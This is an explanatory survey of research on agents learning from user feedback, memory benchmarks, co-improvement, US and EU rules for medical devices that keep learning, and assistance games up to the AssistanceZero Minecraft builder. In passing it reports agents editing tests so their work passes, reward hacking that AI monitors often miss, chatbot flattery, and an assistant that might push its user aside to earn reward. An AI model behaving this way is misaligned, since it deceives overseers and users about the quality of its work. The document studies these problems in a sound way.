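Somebody has to write and update an instruction file. Memory systems save material from past conversations automatically, so in principle a user could correct an agent once and never have to repeat the correction.

*MemoryBench* (Ai, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this helps with new tasks, using 11 existing datasets that cover everyday, academic and legal questions. A small model, Qwen3-8B, answered one set of tasks, and a simulated user told it what was wrong with its answers. The model then answered different tasks from the same datasets, with access to its earlier conversations through one of several memory systems. The table shows some of the average scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

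| System | Open-domain | Academic | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.46 |
| Simple search of past conversations | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| A-Mem | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| Mem0 | too slow to test | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| MemoryOS | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.43 |

A-Mem, Mem0 and MemoryOS are purpose-built memory systems that summarise, link or rank what they store. Ai and colleagues also grouped the tasks by the length of their inputs and outputs. Across all the groupings, the three systems beat the model without a memory in only three of 19 comparisons. Simple search beat that model in five of seven, mostly by small margins.

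The feedback itself was useful, since the model's score rose on most of the datasets tested when it answered the same question again with the feedback still in the conversation. It had much more trouble applying a comment about one task to a different task. Ai and colleagues suggest that the purpose-built systems treat every comment as a fact to look up, when many are lessons about how to work. A lesson such as "quote the statute before applying it" is useful in many cases, while a fact such as "the defendant was born in 1980" is useful in only one. Tablan and colleagues tried to solve this with a memory that stores each lesson as a general rule. A larger model might also make better use of stored feedback than Qwen3-8B did.

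### From words to weights

Changing a model's weights can affect everyone who uses it, and the change lasts until later training overwrites it. Most training methods have to turn a comment into a number before they can use it to update the weights. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that this discards most of the comment's content. A correct but repetitive answer and a short one full of typos might both score 0.8, though they need different corrections. Several methods try to keep more of that content.

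*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues at Meta, 2025) first measures how often users give corrections, using an AI model to sort the user messages in more than a million ChatGPT conversations. About 26.5% of the messages asked for another attempt and gave some feedback, while only 1.25% expressed approval. In one of the paper's methods, the model rewrites its answer using the user's complaint, and is then trained with DPO to prefer the rewrite to the original. For example, if a user objects that the agent changed the tests, the preferred answer leaves the tests unchanged. A reward model removes rewrites that it scores below the original, which should filter out some bad advice from users.

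Jin and colleagues also give the model a short summary of each user's preferences, both in training and in use, so it can learn to leave the tests alone only for users who want that. In a separate experiment on mathematics, simulated users pointed to a faulty step without correcting it. Training on the rewrites raised average accuracy on four tests from 26.5% to 31.8%. The paper's most prominent result is a 77.9% win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general requests. That result comes from a second method, in which a reward model uses the preference summary to rank 64 new answers, so it is not evidence about corrections.

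Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, do without the rewrite. They show the model the user's next message and ask how likely it would have been to write each word of its original answer if it had known what was coming. If x is the conversation so far, yᵢ is a word or word fragment in the answer, and o is the user's next message, the training signal for that word is

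Aᵢ = log [π(yᵢ | x, o, earlier words) / π(yᵢ | x, earlier words)]

In their example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user complains that they asked for one word. Suppose the model gave the comma after "YES" a probability of 60%, but would give it 6% after reading the complaint. The signal for the comma is then log(0.06/0.60) ≈ −2.3, so training makes the model less likely to continue past "YES". The word "YES" gets little or no penalty, whereas a thumbs-down would have marked the whole answer as bad.

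Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four small models on about 14,000 real conversations. Qwen3-8B's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 49.3% to 51.9%, and its score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, rose from 83.9% to 85.0%. Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 on hard mathematics and coding questions. The gains were modest, but the conversations were old records of other models' answers, so the method might work better with complaints about the model's own mistakes.

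Luo, Liu and colleagues put the comment at the start of training instead of the end. Their model reads a task together with the feedback that an answer received, and learns to produce that answer. It therefore learns from bad answers too, since each comes with its criticism. In use, someone gives the model a task and the feedback they would like to be able to give. If π₀ is the original model and p(c|x, y) is the chance that answer y to task x earns comment c, the ideal result is

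π(y|x, c) ∝ π₀(y|x) p(c|x, y)

Suppose the original model edits the tests in 80% of its attempts, and the comment "correct, and left the tests alone" would follow 1% of those attempts and 60% of the others. Attempts that edit the tests and get the comment then make up 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008 of the total, and attempts that leave the tests alone and get it make up 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. A model asked for an attempt that would get that comment should therefore leave the tests alone about 94% of the time. In pilot experiments by Luo, Liu and colleagues, this method matched or beat standard methods that turn feedback into scores. TIDE's source labels work in a similar way.

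Another method trains the content of stored notes into a model's weights. In *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026) had small models play two text-based puzzle games whose rules the models didn't know. Each model read records of its games and wrote down general lessons. It played better with the lessons in its context, but the improvement levelled off as the text filled the available space. The researchers then trained the model, without the lessons, to give the same responses as a frozen copy that could read them. This raised the pass rate above the level reached with the lessons in context, and the next round started from the trained model. After three rounds, one model's responses were about 30% shorter.

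The extracted lessons also worked much better than the raw game records, whereas in *MemoryBench* a simple search of raw conversations did at least as well as most processed memories. This may be because the rules of the games never change, so a lesson from one attempt applies to the next, while a comment on a legal summary may not help with a different case.

This last method is the most direct way to move an instruction such as "never change the test files" from a file into the weights. But the model writes the lessons without any check against correct answers, so mistaken lessons could go into the weights along with good ones. This method also learns from game boards, whereas the other three can learn from people, who flatter, lose patience and change their minds. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, under idealised assumptions, their method makes the model better at giving each user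 what that user wants, but GPT-4o's flattery showed that people's approval is not always a good guide.

A rule trained into a model's weights can also affect situations it wasn't meant for. BlenderBot 3's safety training, for example, taught the bot to change the subject in harmless conversations too. A company that wants all its programmers' agents to leave tests alone could accept some of this risk, but a model's developer probably shouldn't, because millions of its users need their tests updated. These results suggest that training on a large collection of conversations may improve general behaviour, but general benchmarks don't show whether a particular rule will hold.

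### AutoInteract: training for the whole conversation

Users often explain what they want over several messages. They leave out a requirement, see the result, add what was missing and then change their minds. But models mostly practise on tasks with complete instructions. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes AutoInteract, a method that turns these tasks into conversations.

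AutoInteract starts with a programming task that has automatic tests. A language model plays the user, following instructions and personal profiles based on records of real programmers working with coding agents. Some simulated users are vague, and some push back or revise their requests. The simulated user can see the correct solution but must not reveal it. AutoInteract keeps a conversation only if it is realistic and suitably difficult, meaning the model in training scores at most 40% and a stronger model scores at least 70%. Otherwise, another program changes what the user reveals and when, and tries again up to five times. The model in training then practises writing the final reply and is rewarded based on the original tests.

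Li and colleagues trained two sizes of the Qwen3.5 model and compared AutoInteract with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same tasks in their original form. The first three columns of results show the percentage of problems solved. The last shows how much a simulated user had to correct the model on the repository tasks, which involve changing existing software.

| Model and training | One-message problems | Multi-turn problems | Repository tasks | User's correction effort |
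|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, before training | 36.8 | 23.0 | 6.0 | 3.78 |
| 4B, original tasks | 37.1 | 36.7 | 17.0 | 6.73 |
| 4B, AutoInteract | 42.8 | 43.2 | 20.6 | 6.58 |
| 27B, before training | 60.9 | 37.2 | 34.9 | 2.91 |
| 27B, original tasks | 61.2 | 38.0 | 27.1 | 2.40 |
| 27B, AutoInteract | 60.8 | 50.6 | 38.5 | 3.44 |

The clearest gain is on problems whose requirements arrive over several messages. When Li and colleagues trained the smaller model with each task in a single message but kept the rest of the method, its multi-turn score fell from 43.2 to 29.2, so the gain came from practising on conversations. On repository tasks, the larger model succeeded only about eight more times in 218 runs than it did before this training.

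Users also had to correct the models more after training with AutoInteract than before it. Li and colleagues emphasise that the smaller model needed slightly less correction than the one trained on the original tasks, but both needed far more than before training. Perhaps a model that gets further with a job gives the user more to correct. The reward may also contribute, since it depends only on whether the final code passes the tests and doesn't credit a model for asking an early question that prevents later corrections. Because the model is trained only on the last reply, it learns to use corrections it has already received but not to reduce the need for them.

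### The case for co-improvement

Li and colleagues, including Weston, present AutoInteract as a step towards co-improvement, a goal that Weston and Foerster proposed in 2025. Weston and Foerster argue that developers should make AI systems better at doing research with people, instead of building systems that improve themselves, as many hope to do. They expect this to produce stronger results and to be safer, because people stay involved in deciding what to build.

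An experiment by Li and colleagues offers some support. They asked an AI research agent to create a difficult but fair test for other research agents. Working alone, it produced a test that was too easy to be useful, with the main AI model scoring 90 out of 100. With a one-sentence suggestion from a person, it made a different test, on which the model scored 84.4. With detailed instructions and a selection of sources for that test, the score fell to 43.5. In another project, the agent stopped making progress until a person gave it three specific instructions. The model then scored 64.2, compared with 88.1 without them.

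This is limited evidence that people's judgement caused the difference. The person in the detailed condition supplied sources as well as advice, and the comparison with no human help is based on a single run. Li and colleagues also expect the results to change as models improve. If an agent can soon choose a good research question by itself, developers who care mainly about speed will have little reason to wait for a person, and the case for co-improvement will depend on safety.

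Keeping people involved makes research safer only if they can tell what the agent is doing. Li and colleagues tested how well AI monitors could find reward hacking in records of agents' research. Half of the records contained at least 264 commands, and typically only one command in a record was a hack. The best monitor scored 64.9 out of 100 on a measure that penalizes both missed hacks and false alarms. A researcher who relies on such a monitor could approve work without noticing the agent had cheated.

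Another objection is that co-improvement may speed up the kind of research it aims to replace, because a hard test designed with human help is also a good training target for an agent that works alone. It is also uncertain whether the humans improve. AutoInteract trains only the agent, and neither it nor the experiment on creating tests measured whether the people became better researchers.

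## Permission to keep learning after release: medical devices in the United States and Europe

Cursor can release a new version of Composer every few hours because the model only has to pass Cursor's own tests. A company usually needs a regulator's permission or an outside assessment before it can sell software that reads medical scans, and it may need another if it later makes a change that affects patients' safety. Authorities in the United States and the European Union have both had to decide whether one permission can cover software that keeps learning after release.

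### Locked and adaptive algorithms

A locked algorithm has frozen weights, so it should give the same result for the same scan unless the maker installs a new version. An adaptive algorithm changes its own weights or settings as it processes data from new patients.

Many products fall between locked and continuously adaptive. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises medical devices, including software. Its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes a device that changes once a year or less as "primarily 'locked'" and puts devices that adapt continuously at the other extreme. The agency also wants to know whether a person takes part in each change, and whether every device gets the same change or each adapts to its own hospital or patient. A maker could retrain a model by hand once a year for each of 40 hospitals, producing 40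 versions, each locked between updates.

### Why freeze a device

If a locked program finds 92% of tumours in a trial, that figure describes the program that doctors will use. But a program that keeps learning, as the imaginary CodeBot did, soon differs from the version that was tested, so the 92% no longer describes it.

Locking also makes results comparable. Suppose a program scores a growth in a patient's lung at 30 out of 100 in January and 45 in July. If the program is locked, the difference comes from the scans, but if it has learned since January, it might now give the January scan 45 too, and the growth may not have changed. A doctor could check by running the old scan again, but would have to know that the program had changed. Investigators have a similar problem after a serious error, because they need the exact version that made it.

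Finally, no user can corrupt a locked device. A misleading image can still fool it, but the mistake doesn't carry over to later patients. In a hospital, careless teaching is probably more common than sabotage. A tired nurse may dismiss an alarm just to stop the noise, and an adaptive monitor could learn from this that the alarm was false.

### Why a frozen device goes stale

A locked program can perform worse over time because the conditions in which it is used change. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) gives the example of a hospital that upgrades to a new X-ray machine, which can alter the format or presentation of its images. The program then has to read images unlike those it learned from.

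A change in who comes to the hospital can have a similar effect. Suppose a program flags 90% of patients who have a disease and 10% of those who don't. If 100 of every 1,000 patients have the disease, it flags 90 ill people and 90 healthy ones, so half of its warnings are right. Family doctors then begin to refer many more people, and only 20 in every 1,000 have the disease. The program now flags 18 ill people and 98 healthy ones, and only about 16% of its warnings are right. It still catches the same share of ill patients, but doctors may start to ignore it. (These numbers are invented. How fast a real device loses accuracy depends on the device and the hospital, so somebody has to keep measuring it.)

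Drift is a good reason to update a device, but a weaker reason to let the device update itself. The maker can collect recent scans, retrain the model in its own laboratory, test it and release a new locked version. Continuous learning has an advantage only if conditions change faster than the maker can release new versions, or differ so much between hospitals that one version can't suit them all.

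Slow feedback also limits how fast a medical device can learn. It can take months to confirm whether a shadow on a scan was a tumour, whereas Composer usually got feedback on an edit within an hour. A device could learn sooner from doctors' reactions, such as when they overrule a warning, but it would also copy their mistakes. Doctors who rely on a program may also become less able to notice when it is wrong.

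### The American plan for future changes

Device makers in the United States generally have to file a new submission before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. In December 2022 Congress created an exception. A maker can ask the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan together with the device, and changes that follow the plan need no further submission. The plan is optional. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025) is the FDA's current guidance and keeps the three-part plan that the agency set out in December 2024.

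In the first part, the maker lists the changes it intends to make. It might retrain the model on new data to improve accuracy, enable the device to accept images from another brand of scanner, or adapt it to a group of patients for whom the maker had too little data. The FDA recommends that the maker keep the list short and include only specific changes it can test. None of them may take the device outside its intended use, so the maker of a program that looks for skin cancer couldn't use the plan to turn it into one that looks for heart disease.

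The second part is a protocol for making each change. It covers how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test the result, install the update, and tell users about it. The maker has to set the pass marks in advance so that it can't decide afterwards that disappointing results are good enough. The maker must not train the model on the test data, which should generally come from different sites.

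The third part assesses the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination with the others. At a webinar on the guidance, recorded in the FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), agency staff explained that this means comparing each modified version with the unmodified device. This can catch small losses that add up over many updates, which Cursor could miss if it compares each version of Composer only with the previous one.

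Many devices reach the American market because their makers show that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. If the older device has a change plan, the new device's maker must show equivalence to the version from before any changes under that plan. A modified version can be used for comparison only after the FDA has cleared it in a later submission.

If a maker departs from its plan, the FDA may treat the device as "adulterated and misbranded" and try to have it seized. Makers should also tell users that the device has a plan and that updates may change how it performs. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that the August version also covers makers' quality-system obligations and explains when a change still requires a new submission.

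### One update that passes and one that needs review

At the webinar, FDA staff worked through a hypothetical device that looks for cancer during imaging. It is packaged with an imaging drug, and its software highlights suspicious areas as the images arrive. The authorised plan allows the maker to retrain the software to work faster, as long as its sensitivity (the share of real lesions it finds) and specificity (the share of healthy areas it does not highlight) stay above set levels.

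The maker retrains the software as planned and makes it 20% faster. Tests show that its accuracy is statistically equivalent to the original's, so the maker can release the update without asking the FDA, but must still keep a record of the change. Next, the maker wants to sell a version for use with a different dose of the drug. The plan doesn't mention doses, and a new dose could affect safety, so this version needs a new submission.

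Before anyone sees the test results, the maker and the FDA need to agree on whether a pass mark applies to the measured figure or to its whole confidence interval. Suppose the plan requires a sensitivity of at least 90%, and the new version finds 460 of 500 lesions, or 92%. With a test of that size, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 89% to 94%. The update passes if the rule applies to the measured figure, but fails if the whole interval has to be above 90%.

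Small tests make it harder to adapt a device to one hospital. If that hospital can supply only 50 lesions and the software finds 46 of them, the measured sensitivity is again 92%, but the interval now runs from about 81% to 97%. Even if the hospital is the best place to learn about its own patients, it may have too few of them to show that the learning worked.

### Devices that update themselves

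The FDA's guidance also covers devices whose software changes the model without human involvement. The 2024 text describes this as an evolving area with "an additional degree of complexity" and encourages makers to discuss such plans with the agency before applying. Nicholas Petrick, an FDA official, confirmed at the webinar that continuously learning devices are eligible, but neither he nor his colleagues gave an example of an authorised one, and eligibility alone doesn't show that the FDA has authorised any.

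The agency suggests that makers set boundaries on automatic updates. This is easiest when the device can change only one setting. Suppose a program gives each patient a risk score from 0 to 100 and sounds an alarm above 70, and the plan lets it move the alarm level anywhere between 60 and 80. A lower level catches more ill patients but causes more false alarms, and a higher level does the reverse. The maker can therefore test the program on a group of patients at 60 to find the most false alarms it can cause in that group, and at 80 to find the most ill patients it can miss.

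Two tests can't set such limits for a neural network whose weights can all change. Each new version needs its own test, and frequent testing raises the chance that a bad update will eventually pass by luck. Suppose each update that makes the device worse has a 5% chance of passing. If 20 such updates are tested, each on a fresh set of patients, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. A device that learns every night would need much stricter tests, and many more patients to test it on, than one that its maker updates once a year.

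### Europe's rules for systems that continue to learn

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, puts extra requirements on AI systems it classes as high-risk. The law firm Taylor Wessing expects most medical devices that use AI to count as high-risk, because most already need an assessment by an outside body.

According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, a high-risk system needs a new assessment after any "substantial modification". If the system continues to learn after release, a change to it or its performance doesn't count as substantial if the maker determined the change at the time of the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. The European Commission's *Recital 128* explains that "learning" means automatically adapting how the system carries out its functions.

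This is close to the American approach, but the FDA has published much more detail about what a plan should contain. A maker can't specify in advance the weights a model will learn from new patients' data, but it can specify which parts of the system may change, how far its performance may move and what happens if an update fails. In both places, the authority or outside assessor therefore judges a procedure for producing future versions, most of which it will never examine.

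The Act also covers feedback loops, a danger specific to learning systems, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. Under the European Commission's *Article 15*, makers have to eliminate these loops or reduce them as far as possible. aai-institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* gives the example of a hiring program that is biased against one group of applicants and becomes more biased by learning from its own decisions.

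Medical records can produce the same effect. Suppose 100 patients have a disease, the program flags 80 of them, and the hospital gives the confirming test only to flagged patients. The records will list the other 20 as healthy. A program that learns from these records will become more likely to miss similar patients, and if its maker tests it on the same records, it will seem to have missed nobody. The hospital could break this feedback loop by also testing a random tenth of the unflagged patients. On average this would find two of the 20 missed patients, enough to reveal the problem and, over time, to estimate its size.

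A feedback loop can also count a program's correct warnings as errors. If a monitor warns that a patient is getting worse, and a nurse acts on the warning and the patient recovers, the record may look just like that of a false alarm. After enough of these cases, an adaptive monitor could learn to stop giving such warnings.

Article 15 also requires protection against data poisoning, in which attackers manipulate the training data. It requires high-risk systems, including locked ones, to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. A maker that freezes its software and never checks it again could break this rule if the software becomes less accurate as the patients it is used on change.

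### When the European rules apply

As of December 2026, these high-risk requirements do not yet apply. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. They will apply to high-risk systems in a separate list of uses from 2 December 2027, and to medical devices and other regulated products from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned for those products. In the meantime, medical devices remain subject to the EU's existing device regulations.

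The requirements could still change before 2028. Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the law, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), includes a new power for the Commission to limit the Act's requirements where device law already covers them to the same standard. According to Taylor Wessing, the Commission also proposed in December 2025 that the AI Act apply to medical devices only to a limited extent.

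The postponement also gives makers a reason to freeze their products. A maker that has sold at least one unit of a model before the deadline can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. It is unclear whether weights that a device learns after the deadline would count as a significant design change. If they do, an adaptive device could lose its exemption soon after the deadline, while a locked one could keep it for years, even as its patients become less like those in its original tests.

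## Learning the goal while helping: assistance games and a Minecraft builder

Regulators worry about devices whose weights change after release, but an agent can also learn from its user while its weights stay fixed. It can treat the user's goal as unknown and infer it while helping. Researchers call this problem an assistance game.

### One reward that only the person knows

The game first appeared under a longer name in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). Hadfield-Menell and colleagues see two problems with using ordinary inverse reinforcement learning to build a helpful robot. First, if the robot adopted its owner's inferred reward as its own, it would learn from watching its owner get coffee in the morning to want coffee for itself. Second, the method assumes that the owner acts as if nobody were watching. An owner who makes coffee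 efficiently never shows the robot where the spare coffee is, or what to do if the pot stays on the hot plate too long.

In the game, a person and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, R(s, h, a; θ), where s is the state, h is the person's action, a is the robot's action, and θ represents what the person wants. The person knows θ from the start, while the robot knows only how likely each possible value is. Both try to maximise the expected discounted total of this reward. Neither gets extra reward for teaching or learning, but a better-informed robot earns more reward for both, so the person has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to watch and ask questions.

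In an assistance game, the robot helps a person while it is still learning their goal. It considers a range of possible goals and treats everything the person does as evidence about which one is right, so it never has a finished reward to maximise. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, by contrast, learns a reward first and acts on it later. Stuart Russell, one of the inventors of assistance games, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that people can't necessarily put their values into words, and that machines have to remain uncertain about those values to be reliably beneficial.

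### Paperclips and staples

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a two-move game to show why a person would teach a robot. The person makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot watches, then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The robot starts by treating every θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person very slightly prefers staples. The robot assumes the person makes whatever is worth most in itself.

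| Person makes | Worth | Robot then makes | Worth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

If the person makes two staples, the robot learns only that θ is below 0.5, which leaves an average of 0.25. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot with no further chance to learn should act on this average. Ninety staples are then worth 90 × 0.75 = 67.5 and 50 of each item are worth 50, so the robot makes staples. If the person makes one of each, the robot concludes that θ is 0.5. Ninety of one kind would then be worth only 45, so it makes 50 of each.

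Making one of each loses the person 0.02 on their own move but gains them 4.1 on the robot's. This is the better choice when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. A robot that accounts for this way of teaching can no longer infer from one of each that θ is exactly 0.5, but the average θ is still 0.5, so the robot still makes 50 of each.

The researchers also compared the two kinds of demonstration in a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly chosen rewards. In one example, a demonstrator who acted only for the reward went straight to the best spot on the map and stayed there, while one who was teaching visited both good areas. Overall, the robot learned the reward more accurately from teaching. It learned best when it treated the demonstrator as fairly reliable but not perfect. A robot that assumes perfection can't distinguish between rewards that lead to the same best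 path, and one that assumes random moves learns nothing.

### Whether people teach this way

Those demonstrators were programs. In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues tested whether people also change their behaviour when they want someone to learn from it. In the first of two experiments, 59 online participants moved across a grid to one of three possible goals. Some only had to get there, while others had to show a partner where the reward was. There was often more than one short route, and some made the goal clearer than others. Participants who were showing a partner took the clearer route in 1.82 of every three trials on average, compared with 1.05 for the rest.

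In the second experiment, 58 people crossed a board with tiles in three colours. Each colour was either harmless or took away two points. Some participants knew that another person would watch them and then play on a different board, and that they would receive that person's points as well as their own. These participants walked over more kinds of harmless tile than people who were simply playing, and they revisited squares more often (1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10). Going back and forth over a blue tile wastes moves, but it shows an observer that blue is safe. A standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm also inferred the rewards more accurately from these paths than from those of people who were simply playing, although it was given no information that anyone was teaching.

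So people teach roughly as the game predicts, at least when they are asked to and paid for the result. But someone tidying a kitchen near a robot may not be thinking about the robot at all.

### Assuming the wrong kind of teacher

A robot can interpret a person's action literally, as a step towards finishing the job, or pragmatically, as a signal chosen for the robot's benefit. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) give an example in which the result depends on which interpretation the robot uses. A person and a robot take turns adding blocks to make one of two four-block shapes. Two blocks are already stacked, the person adds the third, and the robot adds the last. The third block can go on top or at the side if the person wants an L, but it has to go at the side if they want the other shape.

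Suppose the robot is 80% sure that the person wants an L, and the person puts the block at the side. The literal robot reasons that everyone who wants the other shape would do this, but so would half of the people who want an L. The probability of the other shape becomes

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 1/3

This is still below a half, so the robot completes the L. The person could not have prevented it, because the robot would also have built an L if the block had gone on top. The pragmatic robot reasons that someone who wanted an L would have put the block on top, since that rules out the other shape. It infers from the block at the side that the person wants the other shape, and builds it.

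The table shows how often each pair would build the right shape if 80% of people want an L and those who aren't signalling choose at random between equally good moves.

| | Person only builds | Person signals |
|---|---|---|
| Literal robot | 80% | 80% |
| Pragmatic robot | 60% | 100% |

The pragmatic robot's failures come from people who want an L and put the block at the side without meaning anything by it.

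Milli and Dragan (2019) prove in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* that the four pairs come in this order in every game with a shared payoff, though some may tie. The pragmatic robot is the best partner for a person who signals, so its 100% can't be lower than the literal robot's 80%. With a literal robot, a person who signals does at least as well as one who only builds, and here they tie at 80%. The literal robot is the best partner for a person who only builds, so its 80% can't be lower than the pragmatic robot's 60%. A robot that mistakes a person who signals for one who only builds therefore does at least as well as a robot that makes the opposite mistake.

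Milli and Dragan then tested both kinds of robot on the demonstrations from the coloured-tile experiment. As expected, the pragmatic robot did badly with people who were only playing. But even with people who were trying to teach, it was slightly less accurate than the literal robot, though the difference was not statistically significant. One reason is that the model of a teacher fitted better than the model of someone simply playing for only 70% of the people trying to teach. In simulation, a mixture like this lowered the pragmatic robot's accuracy by about ten percentage points and barely affected the literal robot's. This drop was not enough to explain the result, so people must also have differed from the model in ways the researchers had not identified.

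Giving the pragmatic robot a more accurate model of people did not help. Many details of how people move have nothing to do with their goal, so a model can become better at predicting people's moves but less useful for inferring what they want.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that accuracy is not the only thing that matters. A person who wants the less expected shape has no move that will get it from the literal robot. With the pragmatic robot, they can get either shape once they understand how it interprets each move, even if its initial model of them was wrong. This argument is stronger for a household robot that someone uses every day than for a machine that a stranger uses once. Milli and Dragan also want people to become better teachers, but suggest that simpler robots may help most because people might find them easier to teach.

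### Practising with a stand-in

An assistant needs many thousands of practice games, so developers have to use a program as a stand-in for the person during most of its training. In *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019) trained the stand-in and the assistant together. The two agents moved around a small grid and collected objects of two kinds, such as lemons and plums. The researchers told only the stand-in which kind to collect. Both agents gained a point for each correct object and lost one for each wrong object. The agents could not send messages, so they could communicate only through their movements.

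The agents developed their own ways to communicate. When the stand-in lost points for each move, it moved very little, and the assistant learned to draw conclusions even from its standing still. In this version, the assistant earned 3.2 of the pair's 3.6 points. In another version, each agent could see only nearby squares, and the assistant knew the target in half of the games. When it didn't know, it moved to where the stand-in could see it, which worked as a question. The stand-in answered by stepping towards the object only if they should collect it.

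Ten people then took the stand-in's place. They averaged 4.2 points per game with an assistant and 3.8 alone, while a pair of trained agents averaged 4.6. People with assistants scored lower than the trained pair because in 12% of games the assistant misread the person and collected only the wrong objects. In the other games, they averaged 4.7, about the same as the trained pair.

Woodward and colleagues blame habits that the two agents had picked up from each other. In another test, for example, the agents in a pair always made the same first move, but its direction differed between training runs, so a new partner couldn't know the convention. The researchers suggest training each assistant with many partners so that it can't rely on the habits of one.

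### AssistanceZero: helping to build an unknown house

In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) based their stand-in on recordings of real people and gave the assistant a much harder job. They used a version of Minecraft, a video game in which players build with blocks, with a world of 11 × 10 × 10 locations, each holding one of ten block types, counting air. The person sees the target house as a transparent blueprint, while the assistant sees only the unfinished house and what the person does. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier studies of assistance games. Most of those are jumbles of blocks, but the targets are houses that people designed, so a few blocks of a wall or roof suggest where the rest should go.

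A correct action earns one point and an incorrect one loses a point, whichever player makes it. As with suggestions in Cursor's Tab, placing a block helps on average only above a certain level of confidence, which here is 50%. Even above that level, the assistant may do better to wait if the person's next move will show whether the block is correct. Digging out a foundation after the person has marked its outline requires little knowledge of the goal, while adding the final decorations requires a lot.

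Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, and the assistant learned to build almost nothing. Most of its early blocks were wrong, and the shared reward depended partly on what the person did, which made it hard to identify which of the assistant's actions had helped. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks, with an extra push towards correct ones, raised its share of the house to about 7%. The researchers warn that such a reward could be dangerous because an assistant might earn more by stopping the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

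Their own method separates guessing the goal from choosing what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level. A neural network reads the history of the game and produces four outputs:

- the probability of each block type at every location in the finished house
- the person's likely next action
- the total reward to expect from here
- the assistant actions most worth considering

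A search program uses these outputs to simulate possible sequences of moves, including the person's responses, and scores them against the predicted house. In training, the network learns to choose the actions the search favoured and to predict the target house, which the training program stores and can supply afterwards.

With a simulated person trained by imitation, this assistant built 27% of the house and reduced the person's actions from 200 to 158. Switching off the search after training made no difference, so the network had learned to act well without it. The network needs its memory of earlier moves, and a version without memory made no measurable contribution. The assistant uses this memory to learn about a new house while it helps, since its weights no longer change at that stage.

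### A realistic simulated person

The assistant's usefulness depends on how closely the simulated person resembles a real one. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded 18 building sessions with five people and compared several models of the builder. The table shows the percentage of a house that each model finished alone.

| Builder | After 5 minutes | After 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
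| Maximises reward (AlphaZero) | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Imitates recordings | 17 | 41 | 71 |
| Imitates and plans (piKL) | 44 | 75 | 91 |
| Real people | 42 | 80 | 95 |

The reward-maximising builder worked far too fast and predicted people's next actions poorly. Assistants that practised with such builders did worst with other simulated people. The imitating builder predicted people's actions best, but its small errors added up, as they did for the racing policy that copied clean laps. Planning corrected much of this error, and assistants trained with piKL builders performed best.

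The researchers then compared AssistanceZero with two assistants trained in the usual way. The first learned to predict builders' moves from 10,000 simulated sessions and acted when it was confident, much like a program that completes code. The second was a copy of the first, trained further to imitate an expert human helper. A piKL builder needed 245 actions alone, 240 with the first assistant, 241 with the second and 179 with AssistanceZero. AssistanceZero built 26% of the house, while the other two built less than 3%.

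The imitation-trained assistant learned from only about nine recorded sessions of expert help, so the comparison doesn't show how well imitation would work with plenty of data. Laidlaw and colleagues also didn't test reinforcement learning from human feedback. They point out that judges would struggle to compare single actions in Minecraft, where more than half of an assistant's actions just move it from one place to another.

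In the final study, sixteen people each built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an experienced human player, in varying order. Laidlaw and colleagues did not tell participants which helper was which, and none of the helpers had seen the houses before. Participants rated the imitation-trained assistant 1.7 out of 5 for helpfulness, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the human 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone.

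Participants were impressed by how the assistant responded to corrections. It once built the walls one block too high. The person broke one of the extra blocks, and the assistant helped remove the others. Most of the robots in the earlier cases needed further training before a correction changed their behaviour. Here a single broken block was enough, because the assistant already assigned some probability to the goal of lower walls, and the correction made that probability much higher.

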